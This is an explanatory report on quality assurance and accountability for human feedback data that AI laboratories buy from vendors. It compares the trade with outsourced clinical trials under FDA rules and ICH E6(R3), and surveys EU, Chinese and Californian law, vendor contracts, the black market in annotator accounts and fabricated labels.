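# Quality assurance and accountability for human feedback data bought from vendors

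## How human feedback data and clinical trials are outsourced

Human feedback data consists of judgements, ratings, corrections and example answers that people produce to train or test an AI model. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta buy much of this data from vendors, which are outside companies that hire contractors, called annotators, to produce it. The most familiar kind is preference data, in which an annotator reads two or more answers to the same question and says which is best. Laboratories use these choices to shape how a chatbot behaves, so faulty choices can make it behave badly.

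Quality control means checking annotators' work as they do it. Quality assurance means checking whether the whole process, including quality control, is fit to produce reliable data. Drug companies have dealt with much the same problem for decades, because they outsource much of the running of clinical trials to contract research organisations (CROs). They work under an international standard, Good Clinical Practice (GCP), whose current version is ICH E6(R3), which makes outsourced trials a useful comparison for the trade in human feedback data.

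### The path of one comparison

A laboratory usually orders human feedback data after finding a weakness in its model. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers, as well as people on the management side. They described a common pattern in which a laboratory finds that its model is poor at chemistry, for example, and pays a vendor to find chemists. The laboratory's specification states the subject, the kind of annotator, the number of comparisons and what counts as a better answer.

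The vendor then recruits workers. In its job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor, one of the largest vendors, asks applicants to submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Surge AI, a rival, hires through a subsidiary named Data Annotation, where applicants have to pass tests that mimic the work, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. Successful applicants sign up as independent contractors and receive the guidelines, the written instructions on how to judge. They may not have long to study them. One Mercor worker in Dzieza's article got an offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with the onboarding call 45 minutes after signing.

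The clearest account of what the annotator does next comes from a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the instruction guides and dashboard of an OpenAI project with hundreds of contractors. The annotator picks a task and sees a real ChatGPT user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of what the user has asked the chatbot before. The annotator writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. Under one guide, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two conscientious annotators can disagree over whether a reply is warm enough, which makes careless work harder to detect.

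A reviewer, often another contractor, checks the result. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects where reviewers read other contractors' work, write feedback and look for signs of AI use. Surge combines manual review with performance-tracking software and hidden quizzes. The quiz items, usually called gold questions, are tasks that the vendor mixes into the ordinary work after fixing their answers.

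The vendor delivers the data in batches and pauses the job after each one while the laboratory tests how the data affect the model. The laboratory may then order more, change the instructions, ask for only certain annotators, such as organic chemists, or switch vendors. Dzieza found that if new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's price estimate becomes too low, and the vendor cuts pay or presses annotators to work faster. Changing the instructions also means that one order can contain choices annotators made under several versions of the guidelines.

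The simplest comparison a vendor delivers is a single line containing the question, the two answers, a mark for the winner and a code for the annotator. Laboratories train on this data in two main ways.

A reward model is a second model that learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the annotator prefers. In the standard form, the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. The laboratory then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

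Direct preference training adjusts the chatbot itself, without the separate scorer, to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. It compares the chatbot with a frozen copy from before this training, which keeps the new version from changing too much to fit the choices.

Training uses only the annotator's recorded choice, so a choice that took ten minutes of fact-checking affects the model as much as one that took a second, unless the laboratory gives one annotator less weight than another. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, makes a related complaint about Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better AI answer. He says voters reward formatting and emojis over accuracy, which they would have to check. Chen sells the careful alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the complaint, but his explanation is plausible, and a model trained on hasty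 choices learns to please people in a hurry.

### The market in late 2026

The older version of this trade relied on cheap general labour. Contrary Research puts the pay at about $5 an hour for workers in poorer countries, whom most of Surge's competitors still use. According to Dzieza, the laboratories began to worry around the start of 2025 that this approach was reaching its limits. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, since a computer can check automatically whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so the laboratories began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

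A rubric is a detailed checklist of what a good answer to a particular question must contain. Some workers write rubrics, some grade them, and some apply them to chatbot answers. Others write the ideal answer or the reasoning that leads to it. Mercor also assembles teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants who spend days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of a fictional company. A second team then puts an AI model to work in that company and looks for tasks the model fails. By August 2026, Surge was marketing such simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, as its biggest product.

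Buyers still use comparisons. Business Insider reported that in late 2025 contractors on a Mercor project for Meta were still ranking which model had done better, and Project Lily was collecting ratings in September 2026. Buyers who use rubrics also have to trust a stranger's judgement, because someone has to decide what goes on the checklist. If the person writing a tax rubric is not really a tax lawyer, any mistakes in it will affect the grading of every answer.

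Six vendors account for much of the business. The figures here come from Contrary Research, except the worker numbers for Mercor and Scale AI, which are company claims that Dzieza reports.

| Vendor | Origin | Latest revenue figure | People on its books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Hiring platform, 2023 | $2 billion, gross annualised (mid-2026) | About 30,000 active each week |
| Surge AI | Data labelling, 2020 | $1.2 billion (2024) | More than 1 million |
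| Handshake | College recruiting, 2014 | $1 billion, gross annualised (2026) | Network of 18 million students and alumni |
| Scale AI | Data labelling, 2016 | $870 million (2024) | More than 700,000 graduates |
| micro1 | Expert recruiting, 2022 | $500 million, gross annualised (August 2026) | No figure |
| Turing | Placing software engineers, 2018 | About $300 million, annual recurring | More than 3 million developers |

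The revenue column mixes full calendar years with annualised figures, which project a recent month or quarter over a year, so the ranking is rough, but growth has clearly been fast. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's AI business grew from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. A company growing that fast has had little time to work out how to supervise its annotators.

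The amount of money left for supervision also matters. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, as Lora Kelley reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Over a year, that comes to about $1.5 billion, or roughly three quarters of Mercor's gross revenue. The remaining quarter has to cover recruitment, software, management, profit and all checks on the work.

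Nobody has a good figure for the size of the whole market. Contrary Research cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for 2026, which cannot be right if Mercor, Handshake and micro1 alone have a combined annual revenue run rate of $3.5 billion. Its own estimate is $35 billion to $70 billion. This assumes that half of the roughly $700 billion the largest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026 goes to computing, and that spending on data equals 10–20% of spending on computing. The 10–20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, a company that sells data.

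About half a dozen AI companies buy human feedback data in bulk, in contracts worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024. These companies can also change vendors quickly, as several did when they left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. In theory, this gives them strong bargaining power. Contrary Research notes that they can shift work to whichever vendor delivers the best data, but this assumes they can tell which data is best. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors based on the quality of its data, which is hard to judge from outside.

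Pay has risen with workers' credentials. The median advertised rate across 49 platforms was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, and the typical range was $35 to $150, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) from AITraining.jobs, a job board for this work. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys as much as $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At the low end, Mercor paid $16 an hour in November 2025 for tagging Instagram videos for Meta.

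Advertised hourly rates make the job look better paid than it is. Mercor's $4 million a day works out at about $133 per contractor, less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Rates also vary widely within the same category of work. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, Surge advertised $300 an hour for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners, a smaller vendor, advertised $24. The category is broad, so some of the gap must reflect different tasks, but a laboratory that orders "expert" data could still be getting very different people for its money.

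The projects can be huge. Project Lily had hundreds of contractors, the Instagram project had about 5,000, and some OpenAI projects include more than 10,000, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. No manager at the laboratory can know that many people, even by name.

### What the buyer takes on trust

When a laboratory accepts a file of comparisons, it relies on five claims about how the file came to be.

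1. The annotator is the person named. Nobody has sold or lent the account, and one person is not working under several names.
2. The annotator has the stated qualifications. If the order was for practising physicians, practising physicians did the judging.
3. The annotator judged without AI. All data companies forbid it, Dzieza reports, because human expertise is the thing they are selling.
4. The annotator followed the current guidelines. This covers reading the answers at all, and it covers using this week's instructions in place of last month's.
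5. The vendor reports the work honestly. It has not dropped inconvenient judgements, altered them, or invented some to fill a short batch.

The data file shows little about how the judgements were made. A record that someone preferred answer A to answer B looks the same whether a chemist weighed both answers or an unqualified worker clicked on one without reading either. The file also doesn't show whether claims about the workers' qualifications are false or whether the vendor deleted any judgements.

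One way a laboratory can test the data is to pay someone else to judge the same items again. Surge did this in 2022 with GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion, and found 30% of the labels badly wrong. For example, the workers had labelled a sarcastic "Yay, cold McDonald's" as love. The example is a good one, but it also suits Surge, which promotes its annotators as people who understand humour. A buyer who uses this method pays for every judgement twice and then has to decide whom to believe, which may be easy for emotions in Reddit posts but is not easy for two passable answers about tax law.

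The other test is to train a model on the data and evaluate it, which laboratories do between batches. For a commercial buyer this may be the most important check, but it only measures the batch as a whole. If a few per cent of the choices in a batch are worthless, the batch may still improve the model, only less than it should have, and the laboratory has no clean version to compare it with. If the model gets worse, the laboratory still can't tell which of the five claims was false.

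### The roles in an outsourced trial

Drug trials divide the work among defined roles. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the sponsor initiates and takes responsibility for a clinical investigation. The sponsor is most often a drug company, and sometimes a public agency or a university. A contract research organisation (CRO) is an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the protocol, choosing or monitoring the investigations, or evaluating reports. The investigator, usually a doctor, conducts the trial and directs the administration of the drug to subjects. A monitor, working for the sponsor or the CRO, follows the trial's progress at the hospitals and clinics and compares the reported data with source records, which are the first records of each observation, such as a patient's chart. An auditor,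 independent of the people who run the trial, examines whether the whole process works, including the monitoring. An inspector does the same for a public authority, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

A laboratory that orders preference data has roughly the role of a clinical trial's sponsor, and the vendor has roughly that of the contract research organization. The annotator makes the first record, as the investigator does in a trial, and the reviewer does part of a monitor's job. The trial's auditor and inspector have no obvious counterpart. The similarity in roles does not give the laboratory a sponsor's legal duties.

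The two cases are comparable because in both the buyer cannot judge the data by looking at the finished file. A blood pressure of 128 over 82 looks equally plausible whether a nurse measured it or made it up. To find out, the sponsor has to check the chart, the appointment book, the nurse's training record and the patient. Much of Good Clinical Practice exists to keep these sources available for checking.

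The comparison with clinical trials is inexact in some ways. Phase 3 trials, the largest, usually have several hundred to several thousand subjects, and staff at known hospitals and clinics record the data. A preference project can have more annotators than that, each working alone at home. Annotators also report their own preferences rather than measuring a patient. A second nurse can check a blood pressure reading by taking it again, but a second annotator who disagrees with the first may simply have a different preference. In this respect, preference data are closer to data from a trial in which patients rate their own pain.

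### An example order

In an invented order with ordinary proportions, a laboratory buys 100,000 comparisons from a vendor. The vendor assigns 200 to each of 500 annotators, so only one person judges each comparison. At ten minutes a comparison and $50 an hour, each annotator works about 33 hours, and the annotators' pay totals about $833,000 before the vendor adds its margin.

Ten of the 500 raters choose at random. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose randomly or picked the worst answer on purpose, and doubted that it mattered much with hundreds of others rating too. This one anonymous account shows that some raters do this but not how many, so the figure of ten is an assumption. Choosing at random is also the less harmful of the two, because a rater who always picks the worse answer does twice as much damage.

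The ten annotators supply 10 × 200 = 2,000 comparisons, or 2% of the order. A random choice between two answers picks the better one half the time, so about 1,000 of these comparisons are wrong and the rest are right by chance. The laboratory has therefore paid about $17,000 for choices that carry no information, and about 1% of the comparisons in its file favor the worse answer.

Suppose that all ten are who they claim to be, hold the degrees on their résumés and did not use AI for the job, and that the vendor passes on every choice unchanged. Four of the five claims are then true for every line of the order. Passport checks and calls to their universities would clear these people. Their choices do not stand out in aggregate either. If the vendor shuffles which answer appears first, a careful annotator picks the first one about half the time, and so does someone choosing at random. And because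 no two people judged the same comparison, the file contains no second opinion against which to check any of the 2,000 choices.

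## Who answers for delegated work

If the laboratory in that example finds the 2,000 random choices, it will want to hold someone responsible for them. A drug company has to settle in writing, before its trial begins, who is responsible for what. AI law leaves most of this to private contracts, and nearly all existing legal duties fall on the company that builds the model, not on the vendor that sold the labels.

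### The American rule

The sponsor of a US drug trial must by law choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need, and make sure that the trial is properly monitored and follows its protocol (the written plan). Section 312.52 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR) lets the sponsor transfer any or all of these obligations to a contract research organization (CRO).

The sponsor must put the transfer in writing. If it transfers all of its obligations, a general statement is enough, but if it transfers only some, the document must describe each one. Any obligation that the document leaves out stays with the sponsor. Suppose a contract has the CRO choose and monitor the hospitals, but omits the duty to report dangerous side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If nobody reports them, the sponsor has broken the rules, even if both companies assumed that the CRO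 was doing it.

A CRO that takes on a sponsor's obligation must follow the regulations that apply to that obligation, and the FDA can take the same action against the CRO as it could against a sponsor. The word "sponsor" in the rules also covers the CRO, to the extent that the CRO took over the sponsor's obligations. The CRO therefore answers to the regulator as well as to its client, and it can't use the client's satisfaction with the work as a defense.

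Section 312.52 has two gaps that matter for outsourced data. It doesn't require the sponsor to supervise the CRO after the transfer, and it doesn't clearly cover subcontractors. The regulations define a CRO as an independent contractor "with the sponsor", but a subcontractor's contract is with the CRO.

### The international rule

Section 3.6.6 of the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) allows a clinical trial sponsor to transfer any or all of its trial activities to a "service provider", which includes contract research organisations and other contractors. The sponsor keeps "ultimate responsibility" for those activities, including the safety of participants and the reliability of the data.

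Before the work begins, the sponsor must assess whether the service provider is capable of it and document the agreement. The provider must agree to follow the protocol, GCP, and the procedures for recording data, and to keep the essential records for the required time. It must also agree to give the sponsor's monitors and auditors and the government's inspectors direct access to source records and its own premises. As in the American rule, the sponsor keeps any activity it does not specifically transfer.

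If the transferred activities change significantly, the parties should update the agreement. Preference data orders can change like this after every batch.

During the work, the sponsor should have access to the provider's written procedures and performance metrics. A useful metric might be the share of hospital visits that a CRO's monitors made on time, or the share of a data vendor's annotators who fail gold questions. The sponsor should also oversee the important activities it has transferred, including any that the provider has subcontracted. The provider has to run its own quality management and report incidents to the sponsor if they might affect participants' safety or the results.

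The standard doesn't require a service provider to have a quality system designed for GCP if its existing one is fit for the purpose. Oversight should also be in proportion to the complexity and risks of the trial. Both points would matter to a data vendor that already runs hidden quizzes and manual review, because it might otherwise have to build a second system just for the paperwork.

### Where the two rules differ

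The American regulation lets a sponsor transfer responsibility along with the work. Read literally, it means a sponsor that transfers every obligation is no longer accountable for any of them. E6(R3) does not allow this. The difference matters less in practice, because the sponsor still needs the FDA to accept the trial's data before it can sell the drug. If the data turn out to be false, the sponsor may lose years of work, whichever company the FDA pursues.

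Under Section 312.52, a CRO answers directly to the FDA for the obligations it assumes, while service providers' duties under E6(R3) come mostly through their agreements with the sponsor. However, E6(R3) covers supervision and subcontractors, which Section 312.52 omits.

They also differ in legal force. The FDA's notice adopting E6(R3) in the Federal Register (2025) describes it as guidance that binds neither the agency nor the public, so a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. In the European Union, the main part of E6(R3) came into effect on 23 July 2025, and an annex on newer kinds of trial follows on 15 January 2027. Regardless of the guideline, Article 71 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation lets a sponsor delegate tasks by written contract but leaves the sponsor responsible, particularly for participants' safety and the reliability of the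 data.

### What AI law asks of buyers and sellers of labels

The clinical system keeps the buyer responsible for work it delegates and also gives the regulator authority over the contractor. The EU, China and California all have rules that bear on human labels, but none of them combines these two features.

| Rule | In force from | Whom it binds | Does it cover preference data? | Can a regulator penalise the vendor under it? |
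|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Yes, if the data train that system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Same dates | That provider and its suppliers | Probably, as a service | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Yes | No |
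| China's Interim Measures, Article 8 | 15 August 2023 | Provider of a generative AI service to the public in China | Yes | No |
| China's standard GB/T 45674-2025 | 1 November 2025 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Yes | No |
| California's AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Developer of a generative AI system for the public in California | Yes, in a summary | No |

#### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. Those practices must cover how the provider collected the data, where it came from, and operations that include "annotation" and "labelling", according to the text in activeMind.legal's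 *Article 10*.

No company has to comply with Article 10 yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Companies preparing for Article 10 therefore have little official detail on good labelling practice.

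The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, so preference data qualifies. A company that buys comparisons to tune its own CV-screening model would therefore have to manage them in line with Article 10.

Laboratories, however, use most preference data to train general models, and another company may build a CV screener on one of those models months later. That company has the Article 10 duty, but it never bought the labels and may not know that the vendor exists.

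Article 25(4) is meant to help with this sort of problem. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

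Datasets are not on that list, but labelling is a service in the ordinary sense, so a vendor that labels data directly for the maker of a CV screener is probably covered. It is much less clear whether a vendor is covered when it works for the laboratory that supplies the maker.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that the duty should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerning that system. To get information from further back in the chain, each company would ask its own supplier for what its customer needs. His practical argument is good, because the maker of a CV screener can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify, and a broader duty could spread the high-risk rules through the whole market for digital services.

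This reading leaves out the data vendor in the most common arrangement. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't address the earlier links in the supply chain, which depend on each company's contracts. If a laboratory never obtained the right to see its vendor's records, it has nothing to pass on. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies that supply AI models and cloud services to others would benefit from a narrow reading, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

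In Schnurr's reading, a buyer may ask a covered supplier only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation. He suggests that the buyer should be able to ask for more when the input has more influence on the system's risks. A buyer could then ask for more about preference comparisons that decide how a system treats people than about ones that only affect its tone. For very sensitive information, including how a supplier sources its data, he suggests disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party. This might suit vendors, who guard their recruiting methods closely, but he notes that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for either route.

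The Digital Omnibus also made it possible to fine companies for breaking Article 25(4). The amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the obligations of "providers and operators" under that paragraph. This wording makes it hard to fine a data vendor, because a company that only sells comparisons does not fit the definition of either term. The AI Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A provider, under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

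Read literally, the Act requires the vendor to sign an agreement but sets no fine for refusing. A regulator could argue that legislators must have meant "operators" to include suppliers, because "providers" already covers the other party to the agreement. That is a reasonable guess about their intent, but a weak basis for a fine when the Act defines "operators" itself.

#### General-purpose models in the EU

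The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models matter more to the big laboratories today. Article 53 and Annex XI have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A model's provider must keep technical documentation, including the type and origin of the training data and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. This also applies to American laboratories that offer their models in the EU.

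Annex XI doesn't mention annotators, but the Code of Practice for these models, a voluntary document from July 2025, includes a documentation form that covers annotation. The form has a field for how the provider obtained and selected its data, including the "methods and resources" it used to annotate them. A laboratory that signed the Code should therefore have a description of its human feedback data ready if the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks for it.

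The form doesn't require error rates, or evidence that the annotators were who the vendor claimed. A laboratory could truthfully write on it that qualified contractors from outside companies had ranked the answers, without knowing whether they were really qualified. Following the Code also doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and European Parliament Research notes that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. If the documentation is missing or wrong, the model's provider pays the fine.

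#### China

China has the most direct rule about labelling. Article 8 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) requires a provider that uses data annotation to develop its technology to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules. The provider must also assess annotation quality, check a sample for accuracy, and train and supervise the annotators. The rule covers preference data, since choosing the better of two answers is annotation on any ordinary reading.

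Article 8 is closer to the clinical rules than anything in the AI Act because it goes beyond describing the data and covers how people do the work. However, it sets no sample size or acceptable error rate, and it applies only to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, which excludes most American laboratories. The provider is responsible whether its own staff or a vendor's do the annotation, and the penalties in the Measures apply to the provider. A Chinese vendor can still be liable under general data security law if it leaks data, but its customer answers for careless annotation choices.

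The Chinese authorities have added technical detail since then. TC260-003, a document the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, bars one person from both annotating and reviewing on the same task. It requires a human spot check of every batch of ordinary annotation, and a reviewer's approval of every item of annotation meant to make a model safer. The national standard GB/T 45674-2025, on the security of annotation for generative AI, sets requirements for annotation platforms, rules, staff and verification. Organisations that annotate data can apply it directly, so it reaches vendors in a way that Article 8 does not. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so a vendor can ignore it unless a customer or another rule makes it compulsory.

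#### California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and, for labelled data, the types of label. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so the summary must also cover preference data.

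AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can comply in very general terms. A reader might learn that the developer bought human rankings, but not how many annotators passed a test. The law contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. The vendor doesn't have to publish anything unless it also develops an AI system for the public.

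### What is known about vendor contracts

Because the law provides so little protection, a laboratory relies mainly on its contract with the vendor. Laboratories and vendors keep these contracts confidential, and only parts of them are public.

*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's model card, describes the "data work platforms" that supply people to choose between model outputs, and makes the platforms responsible for engaging and managing those workers. Anthropic also requires the platforms to follow the worker wellbeing standards in its Inbound Services Agreement. So at least one large buyer writes some conditions about the work into its contracts, but an outsider can't tell from wellbeing standards what happens if the labels are false.

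In a 2023 TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had signed three contracts, together worth about $200,000, with the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. The contracts set a price of $12.50 for each hour of work, several times what the workers received. OpenAI told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support.

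Google made a similar statement in 2025, after contractors who rated its AI answers lost their jobs. It told Wired that its vendor, GlobalLogic, and GlobalLogic's subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. OpenAI's and Google's statements concern employment rather than data quality, so they don't prove that either company would refuse to answer for bad labels. But a drug company that said the same about the people collecting its trial data would still have to show that it had supervised them.

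Annotators who break the vendors' ban on AI use face a penalty. On the OpenAI projects that Cox described, contractors lost their work when reviewers caught them using AI. It isn't publicly known what the vendor then owes the laboratory, such as a refund for that contractor's earlier work.

Vendors often give projects code names and have annotators sign confidentiality agreements, and many annotators never learn which laboratory they are working for. This secrecy has good commercial reasons, since a project can reveal what a laboratory's next model will do. But an annotator who sees colleagues inventing answers may have nobody to tell except the vendor.

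We know least about warranties, the promises a seller makes about its product. In an ordinary American services contract, the supplier promises to do the work in a professional and workmanlike way. If it fails, it usually has to redo the work or refund the fee, and the contract often limits any damages to what the client paid over a certain period. If preference data contracts follow this pattern, they give the laboratory little protection, because a vendor could take professional care and still have ten of its 500 annotators choosing at random. A promise that every annotator is a licensed physician is much easier to enforce because it is either true or false, but the laboratory still needs enough access to the vendor's records to check.

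### A subcontractor invents labels

Suppose the vendor filling the earlier order for 100,000 comparisons is short of annotators and passes 20,000 of the comparisons to a smaller company. That company has people judge half of these and uses a script to pick answers at random for the other 10,000. At the same pace and pay as before, the laboratory has paid about $83,000, before the vendor's margin, for work that nobody did. About 5,000 of the random choices, or 5% of the order, favour the worse answer.

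In a drug trial, the equivalent might be a call centre that is hired to phone patients every week and record how much pain they are in, but invents half the scores. The call centre works for a contract research organisation (CRO), to which the sponsor has transferred monitoring and the duty to see that the trial follows its protocol.

In the United States, the CRO answers to the FDA for failing to monitor the trial properly, because it took on that obligation in writing. The call centre has no contract with the sponsor, so Section 312.52 may not apply to it, but people who knowingly invent data for a federal regulator can be prosecuted under other laws. The sponsor answers for any obligation it didn't transfer. Under E6(R3), it also answers for the reliability of the scores and should have overseen both the CRO and the call centre. If the FDA rejects the scores, the sponsor may have to run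 the trial again. It can then try to recover its losses from the CRO under their contract, and the CRO can do the same with the call centre.

The chain of contracts looks much the same for the invented labels. The subcontractor is liable to the vendor, and the vendor is liable to the laboratory for whatever it promised. If the contract limits damages to a refund, the laboratory gets back its $83,000 and the margin on it, but not the cost of training the model again. The laboratory could have a stronger claim if the vendor knew about the script, because courts are reluctant to let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. It might also sue the subcontractor directly for deceit, if it can identify the subcontractor.

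Who answers to a regulator for bad labels depends on the jurisdiction and the product. In the EU, the laboratory has broken no rule merely because 5% of its preference data is wrong, but it could be in breach if its technical documentation gave a false account of how it obtained the labels. From December 2027, a company that trained its own CV screener on the same file would have to show that it had managed the data properly. In China, a laboratory with a public chatbot would be at fault if it had never checked a sample, but might well have complied if it had checked one and missed the problem. In California, the laboratory would have to correct its public summary only if the summary was wrong. None of these rules gives the regulator a clear way to penalise the vendor or its subcontractor for inventing the labels.

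People who use the model are even further removed from the vendor. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The person would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Tracing a piece of bad medical advice to 5,000 wrong choices among millions of training examples would be nearly impossible. A claim against the laboratory wouldn't require this tracing, but a claim against the vendor would, and the court would first have to accept that a set of labels is a component of the software.

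The vendor may also be the first to discover the script. A CRO in that position should report the incident to the sponsor under E6(R3), since it might affect the trial's results. A data vendor has to tell the laboratory only if their contract requires it or if keeping quiet would be fraud. Otherwise it can drop the subcontractor, keep the $83,000 and leave the labels uncorrected.

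## Checking who did the work and whether they used AI

A laboratory can recover the money it paid for fabricated labels only if someone detects them. The vendor is best placed to do this, but it rarely meets the people it hires, so it needs other ways to check who is doing the work and whether they are using a chatbot.

### The trade in annotator accounts

Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires annotators, bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada can earn far more than one registered in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the black market that has grown out of this difference.

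To open an account, an applicant enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a link, supplies an identity document and tax details, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Account traders then call the account "ready to task". Unless the platform checks identity again, anyone with the password can do the work.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, posing as a man in Spain called Bartolome. A trader with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", asked for his personal details and began an Outlier application in his name. Felix used a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through an ordinary home connection, to appear to be in Spain. Outlier texted the Spanish phone and then asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they didn't find out whether the application would have succeeded. But a real Bartolome would probably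 have passed the check, because he would have had a genuine Spanish ID and a matching face.

Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day this way. Another trader, "Rehan", offered an account that he said paid $35 an hour. He charged $70 for it and $30 for a "fraud extension", then asked for another $50 and never handed over the password. So some of the accounts on sale may not exist. An Indian account cost only $25 because it earns little.

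An account owner can also keep the account and hire someone to work on it. The reporters posed as a Romanian owner and advertised a 40% share of the earnings to whoever did the work. On an account paying $35 an hour, that would give the worker $14 and the owner $21. Six people from Kenya replied. One said that the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another, who specialised in mathematics, sent images of projects he had done on an Italian account.

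These sellers had reason to exaggerate, but the trade extends beyond one WhatsApp group. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake annotator accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many working accounts are used by people who were not approved to use them.

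AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that all contributors must verify their identity before starting work, and that it watches for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts where necessary. These checks catch some people. A man who said he managed a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out how it had spotted them.

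The buyer may hear only about the first check. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) allowed the company to share an annotator's information with clients to show that it had confirmed the person's identity before any task. Outlier could truthfully give a client that assurance about a lent account, because the identity it confirmed is real but belongs to someone other than the person doing the work.

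A borrowed account doesn't necessarily produce bad labels, since a man in Nairobi using an Italian's account may be a better mathematician than its owner. But if a laboratory wants to know which answers Italians prefer, his labels will mislead it. The account's test results may also belong to someone other than its current user, and several people may share it. If the vendor bans the account for bad work, the same worker can return under another name, while the labels from their other accounts stay in the data.

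### Unqualified experts at Scale AI

An annotator who uses their own name may still lack the qualifications for the job. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply specialists to train Google's models. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports Inc.'s finding that, between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale's documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT.

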